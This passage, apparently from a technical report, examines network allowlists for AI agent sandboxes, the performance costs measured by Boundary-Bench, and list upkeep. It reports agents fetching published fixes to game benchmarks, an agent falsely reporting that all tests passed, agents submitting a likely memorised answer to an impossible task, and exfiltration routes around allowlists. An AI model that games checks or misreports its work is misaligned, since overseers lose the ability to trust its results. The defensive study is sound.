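The preset list for Codex's cloud service has broad entries such as google.com and azure.com. It includes pythonhosted.org but not files.pythonhosted.org, where PyPI keeps its files, so its entries presumably cover subdomains. If so, the list is convenient, but azure.com would cover every service Microsoft offers under that domain. OpenAI also lets users start from an empty list and warns that finding the right domains may take "some trial and error".

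### Action

Codex's cloud service can restrict requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which are meant to read data without changing it. In OpenAI's example of prompt injection, a script sends a commit message with POST, so this setting would block the script as written.

A GET request can still carry data out, so restricting an entry to read-only methods protects better against an overeager agent that tries to publish a file in the usual way than against an attacker who can choose the format of the stolen data.

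A limit on HTTP methods can also block reading. To download a project over HTTPS, git sends a GET request to a path that contains `/info/refs`, then a POST request to a path ending in `/git-upload-pack`, so named because the server is uploading to the client. The policy in NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference* permits both requests and leaves out `git-receive-pack`, which handles uploads from the client. To permit downloads and block uploads, the proxy has to check the path as well as the method. NVIDIA's paths begin with a wildcard, so git can still download any public project on GitHub.

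Even an entry that names a path can be too broad. GraphQL is a query language that lets a client read, change or delete records through a single path, so the proxy has to parse the request body to tell these operations apart. OpenShell can do this, but the number of rules grows quickly. In NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies*, the example for package downloads needs only two hosts and no further rules, while the example for GitHub's API has nine rules on one host. Those rules give the agent full access to one repository, let it create and edit issues in another, and let it read everything else.

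Of those nine rules, the ones for ordinary web requests limit new issues to the two named repositories, but the GraphQL rule allows new issues without specifying a repository. The agent can therefore create issues wherever its account has permission, so the operator also has to limit the account.

Any rule about methods or paths requires a proxy that decrypts traffic. The AI company Reflection used one in the sandboxes where it trained its Beam model (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Staff installed the company's certificate authority in the operating system's list of trusted authorities and in the separate lists that some programming languages keep, then configured common package managers to use it. Programs that accept only one particular certificate, a practice called pinning, can't work with a decrypting proxy.

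### Caller

OpenShell pairs each group of destinations with a group of programs and permits a connection only if both the destination and the program match. Its proxy traces the connection to a process and identifies the program file that process is running. NemoClaw, an NVIDIA product that runs agents inside OpenShell, also checks a hash of the file, according to NVIDIA's *How do I stop an autonomous AI agent from making arbitrary outbound*. This check stops an agent from gaining access by putting a different program at an approved location. A firewall at the edge of a company's network can't restrict connections by program, because it has no information about the processes inside the sandbox.

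Limits on which program may connect work well for programs with one purpose but do little for an interpreter such as Python, which runs whatever script the agent writes. In the default policy that NVIDIA describes, git may only download from github.com, and GitHub's command-line tool may only read. But the rules for installing Python packages let the Python interpreter contact the same hosts without inspection, so neither limit applies to a Python script.

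These entries also tie the policy to particular software. The default policy works with Claude Code, but a user who runs Codex has to write a complete policy. Until they do, the proxy blocks the agent's requests to its own model.

### Identity

Limits on identity control which account the agent uses and what it can do with that account. In the cloud version of Claude Code, a git proxy keeps the real credential outside the sandbox, and git inside the sandbox uses a substitute made for the proxy. Anthropic says the proxy checks this substitute and the contents of each git operation, for instance that the agent is pushing only to the branch the user configured. A path rule couldn't enforce that branch restriction, because git sends the branch name in the body of the request.

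With the branch check, a manipulated agent can still write bad code, but only to a branch that people can review before merging. However, somebody has to build a proxy that can parse git traffic, and another for each additional service that needs the same protection.

OpenShell has a more general version, in which the operator can bind a credential to a host, port and path. The proxy then refuses to send the credential anywhere else, even to another allowlisted host. For Amazon's cloud, the proxy can also remove the sandboxed program's authorisation and sign the request with the operator's own key. This helps with a problem from the previous section, in which a thief gives the agent a different account at an allowed service.

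Operators often restrict an entry in several ways at once. NVIDIA's *Network Policies* describes a NemoClaw entry that lets a few named programs list NVIDIA's available hosted models and send prompts to them. The entry permits no other requests to the models' host, and the key stays outside the sandbox.

### Time

Some tasks need the network only during setup. Codex's cloud service goes offline by default once setup ends. OpenAI adds that the secrets a user configures are available only during setup, and that Codex removes them before the agent begins. By default, the agent therefore has neither the secrets nor a connection to send them over. Both are available during setup, so this arrangement doesn't protect the secrets from a package that runs hostile code while it is being installed.

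Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, had a stronger reason to separate the phases. They trained a model to work as a team of agents in 147 environments, some of which involved repairing bugs in public projects. They removed the official fixes from those projects' stored history, but in one later audit, agents in 24 of 66 sessions fetched the project or its fix from GitHub. Those 24 sessions averaged a score of 0.58, while the other 42 averaged 0.05.

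The researchers couldn't always cut the connection, because setting up a task meant copying projects and installing packages. They gave each sandbox its own policy and replaced the setup policy with a stricter one before the agent's first command. The switch takes effect only after the proxy has closed every connection opened under the old policy, including those still waiting for a reply.

If the proxy left old connections open, an agent could inherit one and use it after the permission had ended. OpenShell partly solves this problem by applying rule changes on a running sandbox to the next web request it can read. But NVIDIA warns that raw streams, such as WebSocket connections, can continue until they end on their own. An operator who uses such connections during setup should close them before starting the agent.

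An operator can also divide the agent's work into stages. *Sandlock* (2026), which describes a Linux sandbox, suggests giving no network access to any stage that reads untrusted material. An instruction hidden in that material then reaches only an agent that can't send anything. This suits tasks such as summarising downloaded documents, but not debugging, where the agent may need to read an error message, search for it online and read the results before deciding what to try next.

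### Scope

An operator can write one list for all tasks or a separate list for each. Davidovich and colleagues use one fixed list of 205 domains for every task in Boundary-Bench, while Codex's cloud service has a separate setting for each project environment.

Suppose ten tasks share two hosts, and each also needs three hosts of its own. One common list has 32 entries, but each task needs only 5 of them, so every sandbox can contact 27 hosts that its task doesn't need. Ten separate, complete lists would have 50 entries in total. But if the operator keeps the two shared hosts in a preset that every list includes, there are only 32 entries to maintain, as with the common list. Separate lists therefore don't have to take more upkeep, as long as somebody knows what each task needs.

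Software may be able to work out which permissions a task needs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that companies settled for permissions based on job roles because nobody could reissue an employee's permissions for every task. An agent's task arrives as text that a program can read, so the program can calculate the permissions when it assigns the work. The paper concludes that this is feasible but needs more work before deployment.

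The task's text may come from a stranger, such as a member of the public who reported the bug the agent is asked to fix. If the bug report can add destinations to the allowlist, the person who wrote it has some control over the policy. The paper's design also considers the agent's role and a standing policy. An operator can use these as an upper limit, so that the task's text can select destinations from an approved list but can't add new ones.

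A task may also need its own denials. Zarov and colleagues use an ordered list of rules about hosts, paths and methods, followed by presets for common package registries and then the default denial. A preset that is safe for most tasks can give away the answer to a particular one. For example, the public service that distributes Go packages also supplies later versions of the project an agent is supposed to repair. The researchers therefore put denials for that project and its copies ahead of the Go preset. In their machine-learning environments, they allow model downloads from Hugging Face but deny its datasets.

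### One bug fix under four policies

Suppose an agent is fixing a bug in examplelib, an imaginary public Python library. The source code is already in the sandbox, and the tests need 40 other packages from PyPI. The maintainers have published a new version with the fix. The operator considers four policies.

The broadest permits `**.pypi.org` and `**.pythonhosted.org`, with the wildcards read as Codex reads them. The second permits only the exact hosts pypi.org and files.pythonhosted.org. The third uses a decrypting proxy and four rules:

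1. Deny the index page for examplelib on pypi.org.
2. Deny files belonging to examplelib on files.pythonhosted.org.
3. Allow GET requests to all other index pages on pypi.org.
4. Allow GET requests to all other package files on files.pythonhosted.org.

The last policy permits only an offline PyPI mirror that the operator froze before the fix came out.

| Policy | What still works | What it newly blocks | Rules that need upkeep |
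|---|---|---|---|
| Wildcards | All downloads, and every other PyPI service in the two domains | Everything outside the two domains | 2 |
| Exact hosts | All downloads, and any other request to the two hosts | Other hosts in the two domains, including the one where PyPI accepts new packages | 2 |
| Host, method and path | Downloads of every package except examplelib | Methods other than GET, PyPI's other pages, and all published versions of examplelib | 4 |
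| Frozen mirror | Downloads of every version in the copy | Newer versions of all packages, and any contact with PyPI | 1, plus the mirror itself |

Replacing the wildcards with exact hosts adds no rules. The agent can still install everything it could before, but it can no longer reach the host where people publish packages. Exact hosts are slightly more fragile, because downloads would fail if PyPI moved its files to another host in the same domain.

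The four rules about methods and paths block the published fix under its own name, but somebody may have published a copy of the library under another name. The operator could permit only the 40 packages by name, but that would take 80 rules, because each package needs one for its index page and one for its files. Each new dependency would add two more. Even a harmless package would fail to install if the agent discovered it halfway through the task.

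The frozen PyPI mirror uses a single cutoff date to block the fix and every later copy of it. It also blocks security updates released after that date, so the agent may test the library against packages with known flaws. Running the mirror takes storage and staff time, which a count of rules doesn't measure. If the operator copies only part of PyPI to save space, some installations will also fail because the packages they need are missing.

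A package proxy needs less storage than a full copy, but it needs its own internet connection, which carries the risks described earlier. Reflection's sandboxes can send package requests to internal mirrors or selected snapshots. The *Beam Model Technical Report* notes that some traffic still reaches outside services.

The most useful step depends on the harm the operator is worried about. Against data theft, listing exact hosts already helps considerably. The agent can still put data in a request to pypi.org, but a thief would need some way to get it back from PyPI. The mirror helps more because the data never leaves the operator's network. Method and path rules make less difference, since a GET request can also carry data. If the worry is that an agent under test will fetch the answer, listing exact hosts doesn't help, and only the path rules or the mirror do.

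None of the four policies lets the agent read the documentation on examplelib's own website. Codex has a partial substitute, a web search that returns results from an index OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. The index works somewhat like a mirror of the web, but OpenAI warns users to treat the results as untrusted.

### Is a narrower entry always better?

If an operator narrows an entry and changes nothing else, the new entry permits a subset of the requests the old one did. Narrowing therefore never allows a request that was previously blocked, whether harmful or needed.

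The security half of this argument depends on the operator writing the narrower entry correctly and the enforcement point interpreting it as intended. More detailed rules make both less certain. An example in NVIDIA's documentation permits POST requests to `/repos/*/issues` on GitHub. According to NVIDIA's guide to customising policies, `*` matches one part of a path. GitHub's addresses have both an owner and a repository in that position, so the rule would not let the agent create issues anywhere. According to NVIDIA's schema reference, `*` can match across slashes, so the rule would cover every repository. The two pages may describe different versions of the software. Either way, an operator can't tell from the rule alone what it permits and has to test it.

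In NemoClaw, as in Cilium, adding a narrow permission doesn't limit a broad one. NemoClaw's `brew` preset gives the Homebrew package manager unrestricted access to a GitHub host for raw files, while the stricter `brew-balanced` permits only GET and HEAD requests. NVIDIA warns that an operator who adds the stricter preset also has to remove `brew`.

Users who switch to a broader setting because of refusals can end up allowing much more access. NemoClaw offers four levels of access. The default, which is the second strictest, adds several package registries to a short basic list. The broadest, Personal, lets every program in the sandbox contact almost any address on the two standard web ports. NVIDIA recommends it only for trusted personal work.

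*Sandlock* raises a different difficulty: the operator has to fix a static policy before the agent has decided what to run, but the safe policy often depends on information that only exists once the task is under way. It therefore lets software outside the sandbox tighten the policy during the run. The operator can start with a moderately broad list and remove access when, for example, the agent opens a confidential file. This means the operator doesn't have to predict every request, but still has to recognise when the risk changes.

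Narrowing an entry is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than it costs. Let p be the probability that a run causes a serious leak under the broad entry, q the probability under the narrow one, D the damage from a leak, and c the extra cost per run of blocked requests and upkeep. The narrow entry is better if

(p − q) × D > c.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the narrow entry reduces the chance of a leak from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 and adds $2.40 to the cost of each run. If leaked company code would do $1 million of damage, the narrow entry prevents $50 of expected damage per run, so it is clearly worthwhile. For a classroom exercise where a leak would do $1,000 of damage, it prevents 5 cents. It breaks even when a leak would do $48,000 of damage. Nobody has good estimates of the leak probabilities p and q for real sandboxes, so the formula is mainly useful for showing how much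 the answer depends on the damage D.

The right restriction also depends on the purpose of the task. If the bug fix is a test of the agent's ability, access to the published fix spoils the result. But if a company just wants its software to work, installing the new version may be the best solution, and a mirror frozen before the fix would make the agent repeat the maintainers' work.

### A rule for choosing

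A sensible starting point is a list of exact hosts for each task, with the network closed in every phase that doesn't need it. These limits on destination, scope and time don't require decrypting traffic. The operator can then add limits on action, caller or identity where they would block a specific harmful request. How far to go depends on how sensitive the data is and how stable the task is.

| | The task's needs rarely change | The task's needs often change |
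|---|---|---|
| Little to lose from a leak | Exact hosts, or preloaded packages and no network | A preset list of common domains |
| Confidential data, or a test whose answers are online | A frozen mirror, or preloaded packages and no network | A large mirror, with confidential data in a separate offline stage |

Narrow entries suit stable tasks because the operator can write the rules once and reuse them for many runs. If a task's needs keep changing, each extra condition can go out of date. When a leak would do little damage, a broader list is a reasonable way to avoid updating those conditions.

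An allowlist is hardest to scope when the task keeps changing and involves confidential data. A narrow list will keep blocking destinations the agent needs, and a broad one gives data more ways to get out. Reducing what the agent can read is often easier than predicting what it will need to contact. For example, the operator can replace customer records with invented ones during development and run the finished program on the real records offline.

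Some tasks require changing something in an outside service, which a mirror can't do. If an agent has to upload its work to GitHub, limits on identity are justified even when the rest of the task is unpredictable. A check like the one in Anthropic's git proxy still works when the agent's other needs change, because the permitted branch stays the same.

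## What a fixed allowlist costs in agent performance

When an allowlist blocks a request that a task needs, the agent may fail the task or need extra work to finish it. Boundary-Bench, the benchmark that probes its own restrictions before each run, measures both effects for coding agents. Davidovich and colleagues believe it is the first benchmark study to vary how strict the security policy is. They did not test an allowlist alone, but their figures give some idea of how much it contributes to these effects.

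### Twelve agents under three policies

Boundary-Bench uses the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a public test in which an agent works at a command line on tasks such as compiling a program, repairing a code repository or setting up a web server. The researchers tested 12 pairs of a model and a harness, which is the software that gives the model its tools and runs its commands. For example, they tested Claude models in Claude Code and OpenAI's models in Codex. Each pair attempted every task three times under each of three policies, for a total of 9,612 runs.

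- **Open:** the agent runs as root, the Linux account with full control of the machine. It can write to any file and contact any host.
- **Without root:** the agent runs as an ordinary user, with the network and files otherwise open.
- **Full:** the agent still runs without root. The policy also applies an allowlist of 205 domains, makes most of the file system read-only and stops programs from gaining extra privileges.

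The allowlist is adapted from the default list for the cloud version of Claude Code, so it resembles one that people use. The researchers added no domains for particular tasks.

### How much success fell and cost rose

Every pair had a lower success rate under the full policy than under the open one, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and a higher average cost per task, by 16.0% to 167.3%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success but by far the largest rise in cost, while GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest rise in cost and nearly the largest drop in success.

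Part of the loss was unavoidable, because the full policy makes seven tasks impossible. Six require writing to a read-only location, and the other requires access to a blocked host. The researchers confirmed that each of the remaining 82 tasks has at least one solution that works under the full policy. For 50 tasks this was the benchmark's official solution, and for the other 32 they wrote a new one.

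On those 82 tasks, the average success rate was 72.5% under the open policy, 66.9% without root, and 65.1% under the full policy, which also adds the allowlist. Removing root lowered the rate by 5.6 points, and adding the allowlist lowered it by another 1.8.

The table gives the changes for each pair, calculated from the paper's averages. "Last step" means the change from the policy without root to the full policy, on the 82 solvable tasks. The other columns cover all 89 tasks.

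| Model | Harness | Success, open to full (points) | Cost, open to full | Success, last step (points) | Cost, last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | Grok Build | −7.1 | +167% | +1.3 | +45% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | −9.7 | +29% | +2.1 | +12% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | −11.2 | +19% | +3.3 | +13% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | −11.6 | +33% | +1.6 | +6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | −12.3 | +35% | −2.1 | +30% |
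| MiniMax M3 | Terminus-2 | −15.4 | +36% | −2.4 | +2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Codex | −15.7 | +23% | −2.4 | +1% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | Terminus-2 | −16.5 | +34% | −4.9 | −1% |
| GLM-5.2 | Terminus-2 | −17.6 | +31% | −3.2 | +20% |
| Kimi K3 | Terminus-2 | −17.6 | +47% | −5.7 | +3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Codex | −18.0 | +16% | −3.7 | +1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | −18.3 | +21% | −5.3 | −2% |

Each figure applies to a specific pair of model and product, so an operator can't assume that a model will lose the same amount in a different product. Under the full policy, Grok 4.5's success rate fell by 7.1 points in Grok Build and by 13.9 points in Codex.

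### The step that adds the allowlist

Four pairs did slightly better after the last step, the same four whose success rates fell least overall. Their gains may be chance, since each pair's success rate typically varied by a few points between repetitions. That variation gives the average over all 12 pairs a standard error of roughly 0.6 points, so it probably doesn't explain the whole 1.8-point drop. The standard error doesn't account for the choice of tasks, and a different set could give a different result.

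Nearly all of the loss at this step came from agents running out of time. Timeouts rose from 14.5% of runs to 16.4%, while wrong solutions stayed at 15.5%. A longer time limit might therefore recover some of the lost success, though with even higher model costs. Cost had already risen by about 11% on average at the last step, about as much as when the agents lost root access.

The 1.8-point loss still can't be attributed to the allowlist alone, because the last step also made most of the file system read-only and tightened the limits on privileges. The order of the steps also matters, because the agent had already lost root when the allowlist was applied. An ordinary user usually can't install system packages, so blocking the server that supplies them does no further harm. An agent that still had root might lose more performance from the same allowlist.

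### Substitutes on allowed hosts

The researchers also checked which outside domains the official solutions use. Of the 89 tasks, 36 need at least one. Together, those 36 tasks need 30 different domains, only 9 of which are on the allowlist.

The allowlist omits 21 of the 30 domains, but by itself it made only one task impossible. In that task, the agent must count the tokens (the pieces of text that a language model processes) in a dataset on Hugging Face, which requires a file that only Hugging Face's servers supply.

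For every other missing domain, an allowed host had an equivalent. CRAN, the usual source of packages for the statistical language R, is not on the list, but an agent can get the same packages from conda-forge, which is. It can get a compiler from Ubuntu's servers instead of Debian's. In two tasks, the official solution failed on a download that it didn't need.

The allowlist still broke many official solutions. Of the 32 that the researchers had to replace, 6 failed because of the network rule alone and 11 because of the network rule combined with file or privilege limits. If the whole 1.8-point loss came from those 17 tasks, their success rate would have fallen by about 9 points. An operator whose work resembles those tasks should expect a larger loss than the 1.8-point average.

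An allowlist blocks destinations, and popular content is available from many destinations. Blocking the usual source of a common package therefore tends to slow the agent down rather than make the task impossible. For the same reason, an allowlist is a poor way to keep particular content, such as a published bug fix, out of a sandbox.

Some of the substitutes were available only because the list is broad. It includes `*.amazonaws.com`, which many of Amazon's customers share, and the researchers' solutions to two tasks depend on that entry. The list also includes GitHub Gist, where Anthropic's overeager agent had tried to post a script. A stricter list would close some of these routes for sending data out, but it would probably also cause more tasks to fail.

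An agent may run out of time before it finds a substitute that researchers can find, and even finding one may not be enough to pass the task. In one task, which needed an R package for statistical sampling, 88.9% of runs passed under the open policy. Under the full policy, CRAN's main servers were blocked in 31 of the 36 runs, and the agents tried other sources until they found the package on an allowed server. Nearly all of them then calculated the right results, but every run failed because the agents had to install the package outside the usual system folders, where only their own scripts could use it.

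Agents' success rates fell mainly on tasks whose official solution broke. On those 32 tasks, success fell from 70.3% under the open policy to 54.5% under the full one. On the other 50, it fell from 73.8% to 71.8%, which the researchers could not distinguish from noise. To predict such failures, an operator could run a project's existing installation and test scripts under a proposed allowlist before giving the project to an agent.

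### How agents respond to a refusal

The researchers counted refusals only in runs with a complete record, which made up 2,051 of the 3,204 runs under the full policy. The agent met at least one restriction in 675 of these. The proxy or firewall refused a network connection in 500 runs, privilege limits blocked an action in 283, and file limits did so in 158.

Network refusals were also far more repetitive. Runs with at least one network refusal averaged 10.5 of them, and one run had 171. Runs that hit a privilege limit averaged 1.4 such refusals. Davidovich and colleagues estimate that 62% of the network refusals were repeat attempts to reach a destination already blocked in the same run. Package installers often retry automatically, so many of these attempts may not have been the model's choice. No run repeated an attempt after a read-only file error, which looks permanent.

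The wording of a refusal may therefore affect how much it hurts an agent's performance. Boundary-Bench's proxy returns a 403 error with no explanation. The proxy that Zarov and colleagues built includes the reason in the error, so that tools fail at once instead of hanging. Neither group compared the two kinds of message, so it isn't clear how many retries an explanation would prevent.

Agents rarely gave up, stopping early in 2.4% of runs under the open policy and 2.7% under the full one. But when the same pair succeeded at the same task under both policies, the runs under the full policy took 13% longer and used 26% more tokens.

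To find the source of the extra cost, the researchers ran GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex on each of two tasks 100 times under the open policy and 100 times under the full policy. The median cost roughly tripled for both tasks under the full policy. The success rate stayed at about 84% on one task but fell from 90% to 29% on the other. After reading all 200 restricted runs, the researchers attributed 97% of the extra cost to workarounds, such as building tools from source code or finding substitute data. Failed runs cost about as much as successful ones.

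An agent that keeps going after a refusal can also produce an answer that hides it. Thirteen runs of the Hugging Face task passed under the full policy, although the policy had made the task impossible. The automatic check tested only for the expected number, which the agents submitted. The researchers examined one of these runs and found no successful download or count. They consider the result consistent with the model having memorised the answer, but they can't establish where the number came from.

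### How far the results carry

Boundary-Bench's baseline looks sound. Its best score under the open policy was 83.9%, close to the top score of 83.8% on Terminal-Bench's public leaderboard for the same version, 2.1. However, all the evidence comes from this one set of tasks. It is also an older version than the 4.0.0 in Terminal-Bench's current instructions, and developers have since released newer models than the 12 in the study. The paper is a preprint from the company Accomplish AI, which employs all four authors and paid for the runs.

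The study may overstate the performance loss for an operator who tells the agent what the allowlist permits. Boundary-Bench's agents had to discover the restrictions through errors, but an agent given the list might go straight to an allowed source.

The researchers measured how much the restrictions reduce agent performance, but not how much security they provide. Whether a 1.8-point loss is worthwhile depends on how many leaks the full policy prevents.

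### Other measurements of restricted agents

*EverydayBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday online work such as comparing products and planning trips, reports a similar result from a small experiment. The researchers ran Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol on 25 tasks in several settings. The agent scored 77.4 when shell commands had no network access but a search tool was available. It scored 79.0 in a container with full network access and a 3,000-second limit. Cutting that limit to 900 seconds lowered the score by 5.5 points, to 73.5, compared with the 1.6-point difference between the blocked and open networks.

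The comparison is rough because the blocked runs took place directly on a host machine and the open ones in containers, and it doesn't involve an allowlist. Still, it suggests that blocking the shell's network access lowers performance only slightly when the agent can get the same information another way. Substitutes similarly limited the performance loss in Boundary-Bench.

Some tasks may not need a network. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) describes agents working on software for the satisfiability problem, which asks whether any combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. The researchers left the sandbox's network on so that agents could install packages, but disabled web search and told the agents not to use the internet. No agent tried to install anything, and the researchers concluded that full isolation would have been better. But the agents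 might have tried to install packages without that instruction.

Written rules, which an operator might use instead of enforcement, can also lower an agent's performance. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested a one-page rules file with four coding agents. With the file in place, Codex's score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. In 11 of its 36 steps, Codex reported that the work was complete and all tests passed, when it had passed fewer than half of the hidden ones. A separate gate blocked forbidden requests, and agents attempted only five in 90 steps. A large drop in one agent, in a study by one researcher, is weak evidence about rules files in general, but it is a reason to measure how telling an agent about its allowlist affects performance before assuming that it would help.

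Stricter controls on an agent's tools have had mixed effects on how well it performs. Davidovich and colleagues cite CaMeL and Progent. CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection, lowered the success rate by several points and used 2.8 times as many tokens. Progent, which limits an agent's tool calls, largely preserved the agent's usefulness. Each study tested a single configuration, and neither isolated the effect of a network allowlist on performance.

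### An experiment on the allowlist alone

To isolate the allowlist's cost, researchers would need to change the network rule and keep everything else the same. Let S(n, f) be the success rate, where n is 1 if the allowlist is on and 0 if the network is open, and f is 1 if the file and privilege limits are on and 0 if they are off. The allowlist has two costs worth measuring:

- on an otherwise open machine, S(0, 0) − S(1, 0)
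- on a machine that already has the other limits, S(0, 1) − S(1, 1)

Boundary-Bench measured only S(0, 0) and S(1, 1), so each difference is missing one term. Its policy without root falls between f = 0 and f = 1, so the last step doesn't supply the missing term.

Two more sets of runs would fill the gaps. At the study's prices, one attempt at all 89 tasks by all 12 pairs cost about $990 in model fees under the open policy and $1,320 under the full policy. Three attempts in both missing conditions would therefore cost roughly $6,000 to $8,000, plus the cost of the sandboxes. Any remaining money could go toward more attempts at the 36 tasks that need outside domains, where the allowlist is most likely to matter.

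Terminal-Bench runs on a framework called Harbor, which already supports this. According to Harbor's *Network Policy*, a task's settings can give the agent an open network, no network or an allowlist, without restricting the set-up phase. If a sandbox provider can't enforce the requested mode, Harbor rejects the run instead of using a weaker one. Providers interpret lists differently, so every run should use the same provider.

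The open runs should also go through the proxy, with nothing blocked. Otherwise the experiment would blame the allowlist for failures in programs that can't use a proxy. Zarov and colleagues' proxy has an audit mode that records what it would have denied but lets everything through. Those records would also show whether an agent with an open network had succeeded by downloading a published answer. If the allowlist lowers the score by blocking such downloads, that isn't a real loss in performance.

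## Keeping a list current and handling unlisted destinations

An allowlist that suits a sandbox's work at first may later block some of it, because projects and the services they use change. The operator needs a way to write the first list, add and remove entries, and handle requests to unlisted destinations.

### Drafting a list in audit mode

An operator can draft a list with an audit mode like the one in Zarov and colleagues' proxy, which lets every request through and records the ones it would have blocked:

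1. Write a minimal list, perhaps only the model's service and one package registry, and switch the proxy to audit mode.
2. Run a sample of ordinary tasks and record the host, method and path of every request outside the list.
3. Group the requests by host and decide which hosts to add.
4. Check the recorded requests against the new list, then start enforcing it.

Because audit mode blocks nothing, the sample runs should use invented data and no valuable credentials.

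A small sample of runs will miss destinations that tasks rarely need. If 2% of runs need a certain host, 50 independent runs have a 36% chance of never contacting it (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). With 150 runs, the chance falls to about 5%. The operator should expect the sandbox to refuse some legitimate requests after enforcement starts, however carefully they read the log.

The log also records traffic that the operator doesn't want. In one of Zarov and colleagues' sets of bug-repair tasks, agents earned 11 of the 19 perfect scores by fetching the answers over the network. An operator who copied every logged host into the allowlist would have approved the hosts that supplied those answers. A log can also include connections that a hidden instruction caused, or ones that a program makes to send usage statistics to its maker.

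Blocking a host and running the task again is a better test of whether the task needs that host than counting requests. If the task still succeeds by legitimate means, the host doesn't need an allowlist entry. Request counts can mislead because an agent in training that scores well by fetching answers will tend to fetch them more often, so the unwanted host may be near the top of the log.

Knowing why the agent made a request also helps. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes logs that show the proxy's decisions alongside the user's prompts, the agent's tool results and any approvals. When a security alert names Codex, an AI system reads these records and separates expected behaviour and honest mistakes from activity that needs attention, and the security team reviews its analysis. The same records could help a person reviewing a draft allowlist tell a package download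 from an unexplained upload.

Review has to continue after the list takes effect. Zarov and colleagues audited their training records every one to three days, covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions each time. They found that when one route to an answer was closed, the agents often switched to another.

### Growth and expiry

Allowlists tend to grow because people complain about missing entries but not about surplus ones. Suppose an operator adds four entries a month and projects need each one for six months. After three years the list has 144 added entries, but projects still need only 24 of them. If every entry expires after a year, the number of added entries levels off at 48.

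An expiry date also makes mistakes easier to notice. If an entry expires while somebody still needs it, the next request fails and that person can ask for it back. But an expired entry may also make an unattended task fail overnight, so the operator should warn the entry's owner in advance and tell them when it was last used. Recent use alone isn't a good reason to renew an entry, since the agent may have been using it for something unwanted.

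Temporary needs often leave surplus entries on an allowlist. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a security design for nine agents at a healthcare technology company, where each type of agent has its own list. Research and development agents may contact only Anthropic's, GitHub's and a project tracker's outside services. The paper lists temporary access during development as one difficulty in running these lists. The company also found that security settings had come to differ across its agents' machines, which can happen to allowlists too if staff make each change by hand.

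### Changing names and addresses

Even if a project's needs stay the same, the services it uses may change their hostnames. In March 2026, GitHub's *Network configuration changes for Copilot coding agent now in effect* (2026) announced that the agent would contact one of three new hosts, depending on the user's subscription. The change affected teams that ran the agent on their own machines or on certain private networks, and GitHub said they could now remove the old host from their allowlists.

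A team that kept the old host would have a longer list, although its agent contacted no more services than before.

Lists of IP addresses need more frequent updates than lists of names. Maiti notes that content delivery networks and load balancers, which spread traffic across several servers, rotate their addresses, so the operator has to update the list periodically unless it updates automatically from DNS answers. An outdated address can also be more dangerous than an outdated name, because a cloud provider may reassign the address to another customer, and the old entry would then allow connections to that customer's server.

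### What old firewalls suggest about upkeep

Long-term studies of AI sandbox allowlists don't seem to exist yet, but there is some evidence from company firewalls. *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors* (Wool, 2004) checked 37 sets of firewall rules from 2000 and 2001 for 12 kinds of error. Nine of the 12 appeared in more than half the firewalls, and only one firewall had just a single error.

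Wool (2010), in *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors*, repeated an earlier study by checking 84 sets of rules from 2003 to 2005, for firewalls from two manufacturers, against a list of 36 kinds of error. More than 60% of the firewalls had a rule that let some machines contact any destination using any service, which largely cancels denial by default for those machines.

More complex rule sets had more kinds of error in both studies. For the later one, Wool defined a complexity score C, based on the length of the configuration file or on the numbers of rules, network connections and named objects. The number of error types was roughly

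8 log₁₀ C − 10.

A score of 1,000 therefore predicts about 14 of the 36 errors, and a score of 10,000 predicts about 22. Wool recommended giving a new part of the network its own small firewall instead of adding rules to the main one. The equivalent for sandboxes is a short allowlist for each project.

The 2004 study also has some evidence that old rules survive upgrades. The manufacturer had changed its default settings in newer software, which could have prevented five of the errors, but firewalls running that software averaged only about 2.5 fewer errors. Wool thought this was probably because customers kept their existing rules when they upgraded. The 2010 study, which used a different list of errors, found no significant improvement in newer versions.

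These results are only a rough guide to sandboxes. The firewalls came from organisations that had sought an audit, so they may have been worse than average. Wool had also co-founded the company that sold the auditing software. Most of the errors in the later study concerned inbound traffic. A firewall with more rules has more chances to contain each kind of error, so the correlation doesn't prove that complexity makes administrators careless. Neither study followed the same firewalls over time. Still, Wool examined rules that paid administrators maintained to protect real companies, and many were very permissive.

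### Vendor presets

An operator can leave part of the upkeep to a vendor. Copilot coding agent, now called Copilot cloud agent, has a firewall that is on by default. According to GitHub's documentation, the firewall always permits the hosts that the agent uses to work with GitHub. A recommended allowlist, also on by default, adds:

- package sources for common operating systems
- common container registries, which distribute ready-made software environments
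- package registries for 12 programming languages
- certificate authorities
- hosts that supply web browsers for automated testing

This saves work, because GitHub can update the list when a registry moves. But a project written only in Python also gets the registries for 11 languages it doesn't use, and the company hasn't reviewed the entries itself. Some of the listed services may accept uploads, so an operator protecting confidential code would want to check for that.

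Customers can add their own entries or turn off the recommended list. In April 2026, GitHub warned in its documentation that turning off the list was "likely to increase the risk of unauthorized access to external resources". This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the page, because turning off a list of permitted destinations should reduce what the agent can contact if the firewall stays on. The warning would make sense for disabling the firewall itself.

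The preset is also narrower than its name suggests. GitHub says the firewall covers only processes that the agent starts through its command-line tool. It doesn't cover setup steps or Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, which give an agent extra tools.

A company that copies a vendor's preset list instead of subscribing to it gets none of the vendor's later corrections and has to maintain the list itself. Davidovich and colleagues kept their adapted copy of Anthropic's list fixed, which suits a benchmark because every agent should face the same rules.

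### An upkeep estimate

The work of keeping allowlists current depends partly on whether projects share one. Suppose a company has 20 projects and each requests two new destinations a month, for a total of 40 requests. Four projects request each of five popular destinations, and the other 20 requests are each for a destination that only one project needs. A shared list would then need 25 additions a month, compared with 40 across separate lists.

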